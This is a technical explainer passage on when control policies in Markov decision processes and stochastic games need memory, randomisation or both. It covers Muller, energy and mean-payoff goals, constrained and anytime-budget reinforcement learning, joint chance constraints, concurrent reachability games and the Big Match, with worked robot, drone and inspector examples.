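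Casares, Colcombet and Lehtinen (2022) show in *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* that the least memory that suffices for a Muller goal equals the size of the smallest "good-for-games" Rabin automaton for it. Such an automaton may have more than one possible move as it reads a run, but a good move can always be chosen without knowing what comes next.

### What randomisation saves

Without an opponent, randomisation can replace all of this memory. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) shows that every Muller goal in an MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless and randomised. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in each, such that those actions never lead out of the set and can take the run from any state in it to any other. The controller heads for an end component whose colours form a succeeding set.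 Once there, it chooses uniformly at random among the component's actions in each state. With probability one, the run then visits every state of the component infinitely often, so the colours that recur are exactly those in the succeeding set.

Against an opponent, the controller may be unable to keep the run inside a component of its choice. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger show that memoryless randomised policies can still win with probability one if the goal is upward-closed, meaning that adding recurring states to a successful set never makes it fail. The goal of visiting A and B forever is upward-closed, because the run still succeeds if it also visits other places. The patrol robot's goal is not upward-closed, because {A, B} succeeds but {A, B, fault} fails.

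Horn found the exact number of memory values needed for every Muller goal when the controller may randomise. The count changes only at succeeding sets, where all the sets directly below that have nothing below them count 1 together instead of 1 each. In the patrol example, {A} and {B} now share a value, so {A, B} and {A, B, fault} each get 1. At the top, {B, fault, repair} and {A, fault, repair} share another, and the total is 2. Horn's running example has the same tree with different names, and an earlier method gave 3 for it. So the patrol robot may need four memory values if it is deterministic and faces an opponent, two if it can randomise against that opponent, and only one if it can randomise and faces nothing worse than chance.

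Horn's bound assumes that the controller can also update its memory at random. In his two-value strategy for the example, the memory switches from one value to the other as soon as the run reaches the colour that corresponds to a repair, then switches back with probability 1/2 at each step. He notes that randomised strategies with deterministic memory are less compact, so a designer whose software randomises only the actions can't rely on this bound.

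For Streett goals, randomisation doesn't reduce the worst-case memory needed against an opponent. The tree for $k$ clients has $k$ failing sets at the top, each missing one client's responses. Below each is a single succeeding set that also lacks that client's requests, which leaves $k-1$ clients. Multiplying down the tree gives $k!$. A run with no requests succeeds, so every failing set has a succeeding set below it and Horn's rule can't merge any of them.

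### Goals for which a coin cannot replace memory

Under an energy objective, each move raises or lowers a quantity that must never fall below zero. Suppose a robot starts with an empty battery and gains one unit for every step at its dock. Each trip uses ten units, and the robot has to keep making trips forever. It could wait ten steps before each trip. Randour describes a game with this structure and notes that a machine with a separate memory value for each count needs 11 values, although an engineer would just use a counter.

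Now suppose the robot has no memory, and its state doesn't include the battery level. If it leaves the dock with probability 1/20 at each step, it gains 19 units on average before a trip, almost twice the ten it needs. But the probability that it gains at least ten is only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$, so about 40% of first trips start with too little energy. A smaller probability of leaving reduces this risk but can't remove it.

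Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin (2012), in *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives*, prove that randomisation never reduces the memory needed for energy objectives, with or without an opponent. Any run that breaks the limit does so after finitely many moves, and every finite sequence of moves that a finite-memory policy can produce has positive probability. So a policy that meets the limit with probability one can't produce a run that breaks it. Replacing each of its coin tosses with one possible outcome therefore gives a deterministic policy that needs no more memory and still never breaks the limit. The same reasoning applies to the ten-trip deadline at the hub, since any run that misses it also does so after finitely many moves.

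A controller that has to keep several quantities above zero can need a lot of memory. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if such a controller can win at all, it can do so with exponentially many memory values, and that some games require that many even when no move changes any quantity by more than one.

Long-run averages depend only on how often each move occurs and not on the order. If nobody interferes, a controller can count how often its finite-memory policy uses each move and toss coins that give the same frequencies. Suppose it earns most at one place but has to visit another again and again. It could stay eight times and then make a visit, or leave with probability 1/9 at every step, and both give the same average. (The best possible average may require visits at longer and longer intervals, which takes infinite memory. Finite memory and a coin can both get as close to it as the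 designer likes.)

When there is an opponent, tossing a coin can also fail to replace memory for goals about long-run averages. In one of their examples, each round has four moves. The opponent either adds one to the first of two totals and subtracts one from the second, or does the reverse. The controller then chooses between the same two options, and must keep both long-run averages at zero or above. If it remembers the opponent's last choice, it can do the opposite and cancel it. If it only tosses a coin, the opponent can push in the direction that the coin favours. Even if the coin is fair, the opponent can push the same way every round, and one of the averages falls to $-1/4$ per move.

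Putting these results together shows when a memoryless coin toss can do the work of finite memory:

| Goal | No opponent | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A Muller goal | yes | for some goals, such as upward-closed ones |
| Several energy levels, or one with a parity goal | no | no |
| Several long-run averages | yes | no |
| One long-run average with a parity goal | yes | yes |

### When a policy needs both memory and a coin

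So far the controller has had to meet its goal on every run or with probability one. If the required probabilities are between zero and one, a policy may need both memory and randomness, even without an opponent.

Etessami and colleagues give an example with very weak requirements. At a place $P_1$, action a returns to $P_1$, and action b leads to $P_2$, where the run stays forever. The policy must give a positive probability both to staying at $P_1$ forever and to ending up at $P_2$. Nothing in the model is random, so a deterministic policy produces a single run, however much it remembers, and that run can't do both. A memoryless policy also fails, even if it randomizes, because it eventually leaves $P_1$ with probability one if it gives b any positive probability, and otherwise never reaches $P_2$.

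A policy with both memory and randomization can succeed. On the first visit to $P_1$, it tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, and if the result is a, it takes a on every later visit. Each requirement then holds with probability 1/2. The policy needs memory only to record that it has already tossed the coin.

Memoryless policies were enough for several targets in the previous section because the run stopped at the first target it reached. For omega-regular goals in general, Etessami and colleagues show that if some policy can meet a set of required probabilities, then a policy with finite memory and randomisation can too. For a fixed set of goals, their algorithm finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

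*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a similar model in which one goal is a constraint and the other is the objective. The controller should maximise the probability that visits to a marked state continue forever, but the visits must eventually stop with probability at least 0.9. Action a keeps the visits going and action b ends them. Under any memoryless policy, the visits continue forever with probability either 0 or 1. Only policies that give 0 meet the constraint, so a memoryless controller that meets it achieves the objective with probability 0. A controller that chooses once, at the start, between "always b" with probability 0.9 and "always a" with probability 0.1 meets the constraint exactly and achieves the objective with probability 0.1.

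In the first example, no memoryless policy is feasible. In the second, the fixed rule "always b" keeps the limit but loses all of the performance. If the second example also required even a tiny minimum probability for the objective, no memoryless policy would be feasible there either.

As Wagner and colleagues point out, the second example also shows that a designer can't rely on discounting to find an optimal policy under a limit. The constrained problem always has an optimal memoryless policy when a discount factor is used, but solving it with factors closer and closer to 1 need not produce policies that approach an optimal one for the undiscounted goal. Without a limit, a factor close enough to 1 gives a policy that is also optimal for that goal.

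### What an optimal policy looks like

Wagner and colleagues prove two theorems about problems with one omega-regular objective and one omega-regular limit. In both, "memoryless" refers to the product model, where each state also includes the current states of the two automata that check the objective and the limit.

- If the limit has to hold with probability at least $p$, and some policy meets it, then some optimal policy is a mixture of two memoryless policies, each of which may randomise.
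- If the limit has to hold with probability one, some optimal policy is memoryless and may randomise. Alternatively, some optimal policy is deterministic and has binary memory, meaning one extra bit.

The second theorem doesn't guarantee a policy that is both memoryless and deterministic. If the constraint is "keep visiting A forever" and the objective is "keep visiting B forever", the robot at the hub needs either a coin flip or one bit of memory.

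The first theorem comes from a linear program over the largest end components of the product model. Its variables are the probabilities that the run stays in a given component forever, to meet either the objective or the limit, and the probabilities of the actions that can lead out. The program has one equation for each component and one inequality for the limit. A counting argument like the one in the previous section shows that all but one of the components need only one positive variable. In the remaining component, the policy may have to divide its runs between two plans, and each plan gives one of the two memoryless policies.

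In Wagner and colleagues' worked example, the limit has to hold with probability 0.9. Action a leads with probability 0.75 to a component that satisfies both the limit and the objective, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b leads to a component where the run can satisfy the limit but not the objective. On 40% of runs, the optimal mixture picks the policy that takes a, and on the other 60% it picks the policy that takes b. The limit then holds with probability $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9$ and the objective with probability 0.3. They call it a "philosophical peculiarity" that a controller may decide at random between being safer and being more effective, and then keep to that decision forever.

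A limit on a long-run average can also call for memory. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) consider an investor who maximises the expected long-run profit per step, provided that this profit is non-negative with probability at least 95%. They show that such problems can require both memory and randomisation, even with a single reward. If the guarantee must hold with probability one, a fixed rule is enough. As in Horn's work, random memory updates affect how much memory is needed. With deterministic updates, the amount needed for the 95% version depends on the MDP.

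### Policies that switch once a goal is met

Some goals, such as "visit A, then B", are complete after finitely many steps. Logicians call these goals co-safe, and sc-LTL is a formal language for expressing them. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* studies problems in which both the objective and the constraint have this form. The five-state MDP in the first section comes from this paper and is small enough that we can calculate the loss for every class of policies.

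The run begins in one of two states with equal probability, and the controller's objective is to reach a goal G. It must also reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9.

- In the first starting state, action u leads to G, where the run stays. Action v reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put, and from the checkpoint the run returns to the same starting state.
- In the second starting state, u leads to G and v leads to another checkpoint, and the run stays wherever it ends up.

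In the first state, the best policy repeats v until it has visited the checkpoint and then takes u, so it reaches both the checkpoint and G with probability one. In the second state, it takes u with probability 0.2 and v with probability 0.8. Overall, it reaches a checkpoint with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ and G with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

| Policy class | Best probability of reaching G within the limit |
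|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 |
| Deterministic with memory | 0.5 |
| Memoryless with coin tosses | just under 0.6, but never 0.6 |
| Memory and coin tosses | 0.6 |

A fixed rule has to take v in both states to meet the limit, so it never reaches G. Adding memory alone lets every run from the first state reach G, but doesn't help runs from the second. A randomized memoryless policy can reach G with probability arbitrarily close to 0.6 by taking u in the first state with a very small probability, because the run will then almost always have visited the checkpoint before it leaves. But this can take a long time. If the policy takes u with probability 1/1000, it can reach G with probability about 0.595, but after visiting the checkpoint it returns to the starting state about a thousand times on average before it leaves. With one bit of memory, it could leave the first time it returned.

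For the general problem, the paper proves that if at least one policy meets the limit, there is an optimal policy with three parts. The controller follows a memoryless policy, which may randomise, until the run completes either the objective or the limit's goal. It then follows one of two fixed rules, the one that maximises the chance of completing the remaining goal. All three parts are memoryless on the product model, so the whole policy is too.

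The proof improves an arbitrary policy in two steps. Once the first goal is complete, nothing can undo it, so the controller can concentrate on the second. A single goal of this kind needs only a fixed rule. Before the first goal is complete, the proof replaces the policy with a memoryless one that uses each action as often, on average, as the original did. These averages must be finite, so the proof takes any runs that might continue forever without completing either goal and redirects them towards one. This can't reduce the probability of completing either goal.

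Standard constrained-MDP theory doesn't cover this case because it relies on matching any policy's occupancy measure with a memoryless policy's over the whole run. That typically requires a discount factor, or a model in which the run ends at a single set of targets. This case has no discounting, and the run continues after reaching one target set because it may still need to reach the other. The switch solves this by limiting the matching argument to the part of the run before the first goal is completed.

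The paper tests the method on a grid of four by five cells, where the robot should visit A and then B, and must visit C with at least a set probability. The robot sometimes slips sideways into cells along the route that trap it permanently. The policy randomises only in the cell containing A, where it chooses between two options, and only the odds of that choice change as the required probability rises. When the required probability is below about 0.21, the optimal policy is the deterministic one that ignores the requirement to visit C. Above 0.64, no policy can meet the requirement.

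The method doesn't carry over directly to goals about what happens infinitely often. The controller can't confirm from any finite part of a run that the robot will keep visiting a place, so it never reaches a point where it could switch. In the example where visits to a marked state must eventually stop on 90% of runs, the controller has to commit to one goal without ever having completed either.

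## Limits that must hold on every run or after every history

A limit on an average lets good runs make up for bad ones, and many people would not call the result safe. The delivery robot that takes route b on a quarter of its trips meets the 10% limit, since 90% of all its trips are safe. But 40% of the trips on route b end unsafely, so people near the robot on those trips face four times the risk that the limit allows on average.

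*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how odd the resulting behaviour can be. A rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Rocks in a tunnel do 10 units of damage to the rover's wheels, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward, but it has rocks with probability 0.5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so a reading of "rocks" raises the expected damage in A to 8, and a reading of "no rocks" lowers it to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that takes A whatever the sensor shows has an expected damage of $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$, which meets the limit.

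In a simplified version of the problem, the optimal policy sends the rover into a probably rocky tunnel on half of its runs, even though the rover could still choose an action that keeps the expected damage within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The rover does not choose its actions at random, so banning randomisation would not prevent this. It happens because the damage limit applies only to an average, and only at the start.

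The same averaging occurs in language model training. Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful subject to a limit on harm, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives as an average score over prompts and responses. If harmless responses get negative scores, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4, which is within a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its experiments, once a model met the average limit, further training under that limit did not make it safer, even though it still often gave unsafe responses.

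A designer who accepts the objection can change the limit. Whether coins and memory are still useful then depends on the new wording:

| Limit | Can a coin toss help? | What may the policy need to remember? |
|---|---|---|
| No run ever enters a forbidden state | no | nothing |
| No run's total cost ever exceeds a budget | no | the cost so far |
| After every history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost stays within a limit | no | the cost so far |
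| After every history, the expected future cost stays within a limit | yes | a target for the rest of the run |
| At most a set share of runs is ever unsafe | yes | whether this run has already been unsafe |

### Forbidden states

If no run may ever enter certain states, a designer can work out the safe actions state by state:

1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading to a deleted state.
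3. Delete every state that has no actions left, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never fall down a staircase. On a wet patch of floor beside the stairs, every action has a 1% chance of making the robot skid over the edge, so the procedure deletes the wet patch along with the staircase. At a doorway further back, the robot can cross the patch or take a detour, and the procedure deletes only the crossing action.

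A policy keeps every run safe exactly when it uses only the actions that remain. Whether an action remains depends on the state and not on how the robot got there, so memory is of no use. The remaining states and actions form an ordinary MDP without limits, and for one discounted reward some fixed rule is optimal in it. If the procedure deletes the starting state, no policy is safe at all. (Almost-sure limits on what happens infinitely often are more demanding, and by the theorem of Wagner and colleagues they can require a coin or an extra bit.)

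Limits on torque, speed or force at each step also belong here if the state and action determine the quantity. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these operating limits with limits on fuel or total exposure, where each step uses up part of an allowance.

### Budgets that no run may exceed

Suppose an electric van sets out with 10 units of energy. It uses 3 units to reach a depot in light traffic and 7 in heavy traffic, and the two are equally likely. At the depot, it can either accept an extra job, which uses 5 units and earns 60, or stop for the day.

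| Traffic | Used on reaching the depot | Used after the extra job | Within the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 8 | yes |
| Heavy | 7 | 12 | no |

If the state records only the van's position, both rows have the same state. A fixed rule that accepts the job would strand the van on half of its runs, so the only feasible fixed rule always refuses and earns nothing. A policy that tracks the energy used can accept after light traffic and refuse after heavy traffic, which earns 30 on average and never runs the van out of energy.

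Randomization can't replace this memory. If the van accepts with probability $p$ regardless of the traffic, it runs out on a fraction $p/2$ of its runs, which is above zero for any positive $p$.

An average limit of 10 would allow the van to accept every time, since $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 12 = 10$. Tightening the average doesn't solve the problem, because a van that ignores its energy use is sure never to run out only when the limit is lowered to 5, and then it never accepts the job.

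McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with the same structure, one state and two steps. The reward for the extra job can be arbitrarily large, so the loss from ignoring past costs has no upper bound. They also prove that, besides the state and the time, the policy needs to remember only the total cost so far. Milosevic and colleagues similarly conclude that their training method, which reacts to each violation as it occurs, can't reproduce an exact budget for each run unless the state includes the accumulated cost.

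McMahan and Zhu's proof that policies don't need coin tosses adds one step to the previous section's argument for energy objectives. In both arguments, replacing each coin toss with one of its possible outcomes can't produce a run that breaks the limit. McMahan and Zhu always choose the outcome with the highest expected reward from that point on, so the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the old one's.

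Randomisation doesn't help memoryless policies here either. If a memoryless randomised policy never exceeds the budget, neither does any memoryless deterministic policy that picks, in each state, an action the randomised policy might take there. For a discounted reward, at least one of these deterministic policies does at least as well as the randomised one.

Checking that the next action fits the budget is not always enough. A van with 4 units of charge left can make a 3-unit trip, but it will be stuck if the nearest charger is then 2 units away. McMahan and Zhu show that this check is exact if an action that uses none of the budget is always available. Otherwise the planner has to look further ahead.

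With a single budget and no negative costs, a fixed rule can always keep the guarantee if any policy can. In each state, it takes the action with the smallest worst-case future cost, regardless of the cost already accumulated. For the van, this means refusing the job, which loses only reward.

With two budgets, a fixed rule may be unable to guarantee that both limits are met. Suppose a robot has two identical holes to drill and two drill bits, each of which can safely drill one more hole. A fixed rule uses the same bit for both holes and breaks a limit. If the robot flips a fair coin before each hole to choose a bit, it still breaks a limit on half of the runs. A robot that remembers which bit it used can choose the other one for the second hole and meet both limits.

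McMahan and Zhu use a longer version of this problem, with loads of different sizes, to prove that even finding a feasible policy for two budgets is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Finding the best policy for one budget is also NP-hard, because choosing which jobs to accept is a version of the knapsack problem, where a traveller packs the most valuable items that a bag can hold. The difficulty comes from how many different totals a run can reach. If the van measures energy in whole units, there are only eleven totals from 0 to 10, and the problem is easy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation algorithm for harder cases.

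Anyone certifying such a policy should also check how close the runs come to the budget, because a small change in the budget can cause a jump in the best achievable reward. If the battery held 8 units, the van could still accept the job after light traffic and earn 30 on average, but at 7.99 units it could never accept and would earn nothing. Rounding therefore needs care. McMahan and Zhu round costs down, which preserves the full reward but can exceed the budget by a small margin. Planning with a budget reduced by that margin restores the guarantee, but can lose a lot of reward if the reduction crosses one of these jumps.

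### Expected costs after every history

A strict budget would keep the rover out of any tunnel that might contain rocks, however unlikely they were. Ho and colleagues propose an intermediate limit: after every history, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must be at most 5. When the sensor reads "rocks", tunnel A has an expected damage of 8, so the rover can't take it. When the sensor reads "no rocks", the expected damage is 2, so the rover can take A, even though it will still hit rocks there on one run in five.

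On a larger version of the tunnel problem, the policy from an existing solver for average limits took tunnel A 51% of the time even after observing rocks there. It earned 1.61 on average but broke the stricter limit on half of its runs. The policy that Ho and colleagues computed earned 1.03 and never broke the stricter limit.

They prove that deterministic policies are enough under their limit. If a policy chooses an action by coin toss, the result becomes part of the history, and the limit applies again after it. Every action the coin might select must therefore meet the limit on its own, so the policy can take the best of them.

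Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, leave out past costs and limit only the future. Each state $s$ has its own limit $\theta(s)$, and for every history $h$ that the policy can produce, ending in state $s_t$ at step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} c(s_k,a_k) \,\Big|\, h\Big] \le \theta(s_t).$$

The drone in the first section that kept flying through storms would break such a limit, no matter how rare the storms were. A quiet start also doesn't raise the limit for the rest of the run.

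Their example has four states. The run starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, moves to $s_3$ and then ends in a terminal state. At $s_3$, action a has no reward or cost, while action b has a reward and a cost of 1 each. All other rewards and costs are zero. The cost limit is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 at $s_2$ and $s_3$. For example, a hospital cart might carry either a patient ($s_1$) or linen ($s_2$) to the same corridor ($s_3$), where a bumpy short cut (action b) saves time.

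If a memoryless policy takes action b at $s_3$ with positive probability $q$, the expected future cost at $s_1$ is $\gamma q$, which is above the limit of 0. The policy must therefore always take action a, and its value is 0. Letting the policy depend on time doesn't help, because every run reaches $s_3$ at the same step. A policy that remembers the starting state can take action a after $s_1$ and action b after $s_2$. It earns 1 on half of the runs, one step after the start, so its value is $\gamma/2$.

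Randomizing can still help under this kind of limit. If the limit at $s_3$ were 1/2, a policy with memory could use a fair coin to choose between a and b after $s_2$ and earn $\gamma/4$, while a deterministic policy would earn nothing. Once the policy has taken b, no later limit includes that cost. Ho and colleagues' limit does include past costs, so randomizing can't help there.

Gan and Mandal also prove that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and so is finding one close to the best, even if it may exceed each limit by a small amount. They start from the logic problem of making each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$", holds. In their MDP, a run begins at a random clause, moves to one of its variables and takes an action there that stands for "true" or "false". The rewards and limits ensure that the run earns the full reward only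 if this value makes the clause hold. A memoryless policy must give a variable the same value whichever clause the run came from, so it can earn the full reward on every run only by solving the logic problem. A policy with memory can make the same variable true for one clause and false for another, so it can earn the full reward without solving that problem.

For policies with memory, a polynomial-time method called value-set iteration computes which pairs of expected future reward and cost a feasible policy can achieve from each state. It starts with a square that contains every conceivable pair, then repeatedly removes pairs whose cost is above the state's limit and pairs that no choice of actions can produce from those still available at the next states. Rounding to a grid makes the process stop after finitely many rounds.

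The controller then picks the pair with the highest reward at the starting state as its target. At each step, a linear program splits the target into a probability for each action and a new target for each possible next state. In the four-state example, the target at $s_3$ is $(0,0)$ on runs from $s_1$ and $(1,1)$ on runs from $s_2$. The controller stores only these two numbers, however long the history is. For a fixed discount factor and any tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the method finds a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and whose expected future cost never exceeds a limit by more than $\delta$. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Lowering every limit by $\delta$ first prevents any excess over the original limits, but gives up some reward.

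If there is only one type of cost, a fixed rule can still meet limits of this kind whenever any policy can. The rule can minimise expected future cost from every state, provided it avoids states where the limit cannot be met. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a crowded hall, with an expected cost of 1 from the hall onwards, or go around the building at a cost of 2. If the limit in the hall is 0.5, the lower-cost route breaks it, while the longer one may satisfy every limit.

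The designer therefore first deletes each state whose lowest possible future cost is above its limit, then the actions that might lead there and any states left without actions. These deletions can raise the lowest cost from other states, so the designer recalculates and repeats until nothing changes. No feasible policy visits a deleted state. In the model that remains, the fixed rule with the lowest cost meets the limit everywhere, because the lowest future cost from a state doesn't depend on the history. So finding a feasible fixed rule is easy, and requiring one loses only reward, although in the four-state example it loses all of the reward.

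### When a run has already been unsafe

In control engineering, a joint chance constraint limits the share of runs that are ever unsafe. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) studies this constraint for runs of fixed length. The optimal policy picks one of two deterministic policies at random at the start of the run, and both use a flag that records whether the run has been unsafe so far.

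For example, suppose a drone must stay out of a restricted zone on at least 95% of its flights. Wind blows it into the zone on 5% of flights, and it then leaves. Every flight later reaches the same point, where a short cut through the zone would save ten minutes. Without a flag, the drone can never take the short cut, because taking it on flights that have stayed out of the zone would break the limit. With a flag, it can take the short cut only on flights that have already entered the zone. This shortens the average flight by half a minute and keeps the share of flights that enter the zone at 5%, but the number of entries rises from five to ten per hundred flights.

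To compute the optimal policy, Schmid and colleagues add a bonus for every run whose flag is still "safe" at the end. For a given bonus, the problem has a single objective, so it has an optimal deterministic policy that depends on the state, the flag and the time. They adjust the bonus until they have one policy that is slightly less safe than required and one that is slightly safer. They then draw one of the two at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the probability of a safe run is exactly the required level.

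They compare this with an older method that penalises every unsafe step. In a simulation of a vehicle that should avoid a restricted area with probability 0.9, both methods reached that probability, and the new policy had an average cost of 7260, compared with 7580 for the older one. After entering the restricted area, the older policy left as fast as possible, while the new one continued through it.

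In a second simulation, a fishery had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 0.75. The new policy caught 130.13 units of fish on average, and the older method caught 121.69. When the stock was already at high risk, the new policy tried to catch all the remaining fish. The older method avoided a collapse until near the end, then chose catches that caused one when the penalty would apply to only the few remaining steps.

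Penalising each unsafe step can also favour the less safe policy. Schmid and colleagues compare a policy that is unsafe for three consecutive steps on 10% of runs with one that is unsafe only at the last step on 20% of runs. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second policy receives the smaller penalty even though it is unsafe on twice as many runs.

Schmid and colleagues call the behaviour of their optimal policies "controversial" for many applications. Such a policy may violate the limit when doing so lowers the average cost, and after a violation, staying safe brings no further benefit. They consider this appropriate when the task restarts from the same state many times and a violation makes the limit irrelevant for the rest of the run. A crash does this for a drone, but a flight over a crowd does not, because the drone could fly over the crowd again and hurt people.

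Dropping the flag removes some of this behaviour. In the example, the drone would have to avoid the short cut on every flight. But even a fixed rule can detect a violation while the drone is inside the zone, and leaving quickly may then bring no benefit. If the state includes the time, a fixed rule can still meet the limit whenever any policy can, as with other single limits on the probability of being unsafe.

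Another remedy is to change the objective. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) minimise the expected cost of safe runs only, so that low-cost unsafe runs don't improve the objective. They argue that the cost of an unsafe run often doesn't matter, as with the battery use of a quadcopter that has crashed.

A designer who wants protection to continue after a violation can instead limit the expected number of future entries after every history, as Gan and Mandal's model allows. If the limit is 0.05 where the short cut begins, the drone can take the short cut with probability at most 5%, whether or not it has entered the zone before.

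## Opponents and hidden information

Each day, an inspector can check one of two sites, and a smuggler who knows the inspector's policy moves one shipment through one of them. If the inspector always checks site A, the smuggler always uses site B and the inspector catches nothing. Memory doesn't help, because the smuggler can also predict an inspector who alternates between the sites or follows any other fixed schedule. If the inspector chooses a site by tossing a fair coin every morning, the inspector catches half of the shipments on average, whatever the smuggler does.

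No deterministic policy can guarantee catching at least 40% of shipments, even though this is a single requirement. Without an opponent, a single limit on an expected quantity never makes randomization necessary for feasibility. The averaging argument behind that result still works for each of the smuggler's choices separately. If he uses A, always checking A does at least as well as flipping a coin, and likewise for B. But he chooses after the inspector has settled on a policy, so one policy has to do well against both choices. In effect, a requirement against an opponent contains one limit for everything the opponent might do, so the inspector faces the two-target problem again, where no deterministic policy was feasible.

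A randomized policy with poorly chosen probabilities may be no safer than a deterministic one. Suppose a missed shipment does 2 units of damage at A and 1 unit at B. If the inspector checks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected damage is $2(1-p)$ when the smuggler uses A and $p$ when he uses B. The best choice is $p = 2/3$, which limits the expected damage to 2/3 of a unit at either site. With a fair coin, the smuggler can do 1 unit of expected damage by using A, the same as he could do at B if the inspector always checked A.

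The inspector also has to toss the coin every day. If she tosses it once and then checks the same site forever, she catches half of the shipments on the first day and none once the smuggler has seen where she goes. Choosing at random among fixed rules at the start was enough for limits on discounted cost, but it fails against an opponent who watches and adapts.

### When the players take turns

The inspector's coin toss works because both sides choose at the same time. If the smuggler moved first and the inspector saw his choice, she would catch everything with the fixed rule "check the site in use". If she moved first and the smuggler saw her choice, she would catch nothing, even by tossing a coin. In both cases, the second player sees the result of any toss before replying, so the first player can do just as well by picking the best option directly.

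*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) confirms this for games in which the controller tries to reach a target. If the players take turns and see everything, a memoryless deterministic policy reaches the target with probability one whenever any policy can, even if some moves are random. Other omega-regular objectives may require memory in such games, but a controller with enough memory never needs to randomize.

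Randour describes a result by Gimbert and Zielonka for turn-based games without chance. If fixed rules are enough for each player in every game where that player makes all the moves, they are also enough for both players when they play against each other. A designer can therefore check an objective on graphs with no opponent, which is much easier.

### Goals that a controller can approach but never be sure of

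When the players move at the same time, "the controller can reach the target" can mean three different things, and de Alfaro and colleagues show that they need different policies:

| Guarantee against every opponent | Policy needed | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Every run reaches the target | a fixed rule | at most the number of states |
| The probability is one | memoryless, perhaps with a coin | no upper limit, but a finite average |
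| The probability is as close to one as the designer likes | memoryless, perhaps with a coin, and a different policy for each level | the average may grow without limit as the level approaches one |

According to *A Survey of Stochastic Omega Regular Games*, all three guarantees coincide in turn-based games without chance, and the last two still coincide in turn-based games with chance.

The middle row covers an inspector who needs to catch the smuggler only once. If she makes her choice each day by flipping a fair coin, she succeeds with probability one, after two days on average, but she cannot guarantee success by any fixed day.

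De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate the bottom row with a snowball fight. A runner hides behind a hill and wants to get home dry. His opponent has one snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs just as the opponent waits or throws. The runner gets wet only if he runs when she throws. If he runs while she waits, he gets home, and if she throws while he hides, he is out of danger.

A runner with a deterministic policy fails, because the opponent knows when he will run and throws then, or waits forever if he never runs. If the runner randomizes, running with probability $p$ in each round, the opponent throws as he runs with probability at most $p$, so he gets home with probability at least $1-p$. With $p = 0.01$, that probability is at least 99%, but he hides for about a hundred rounds on average if the opponent keeps waiting. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% lengthens the wait to about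 a thousand rounds. No policy can meet a specification that requires probability one, because the runner has to risk running in some round, and the opponent may throw in that round.

De Alfaro and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds every state from which the controller can reach the target with probability one:

1. Find the states where the opponent can keep the game away from the target forever.
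2. Remove every move of the controller that might lead to one of them, and every state where the controller has no move left.
3. Repeat with the remaining moves until nothing changes.

In the remaining states, the controller picks uniformly at random among the moves it has left. In the snowball fight, the algorithm removes running as a move because the runner might get wet. The runner can then only hide, and the opponent can wait forever, so the algorithm removes the hiding place too.

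The opponent's safety goal in this game is to keep the runner from getting home. She can keep his probability of success below 100%, but she can't hold it below any lower fixed level. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that she needs infinite memory to do this if she can randomise only her actions. She must always have some chance of throwing in the next round, but those chances must shrink fast enough that she may never throw. Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, show that two memory values are enough if she also draws the starting value at random. With one value she never throws, and with the other she throws with probability 1/2 in every round. The runner can't tell which she has drawn, so waiting might last forever and running always carries a risk. That risk can be tiny, though. If he first runs in round ten, she hits him with a probability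 of about one in two thousand.

### The Big Match

In the games discussed so far, a controller that could randomize needed little or no memory. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, has only one state where decisions still matter, yet a controller without memory can guarantee nothing in it.

Suppose a regulator watches a factory that either pollutes or complies each day. Each morning, the regulator decides whether to make a raid, without knowing what the factory will do that day. There can be only one raid. If it finds pollution, the factory has to comply from then on. If it finds nothing, the regulator loses its powers and the factory pollutes forever. The regulator earns a point for each clean day, and also for the day of a successful raid:

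| | Factory pollutes | Factory complies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator raids | 1 today and every day after | 0 today and every day after |
| Regulator waits | 0 today | 1 today |

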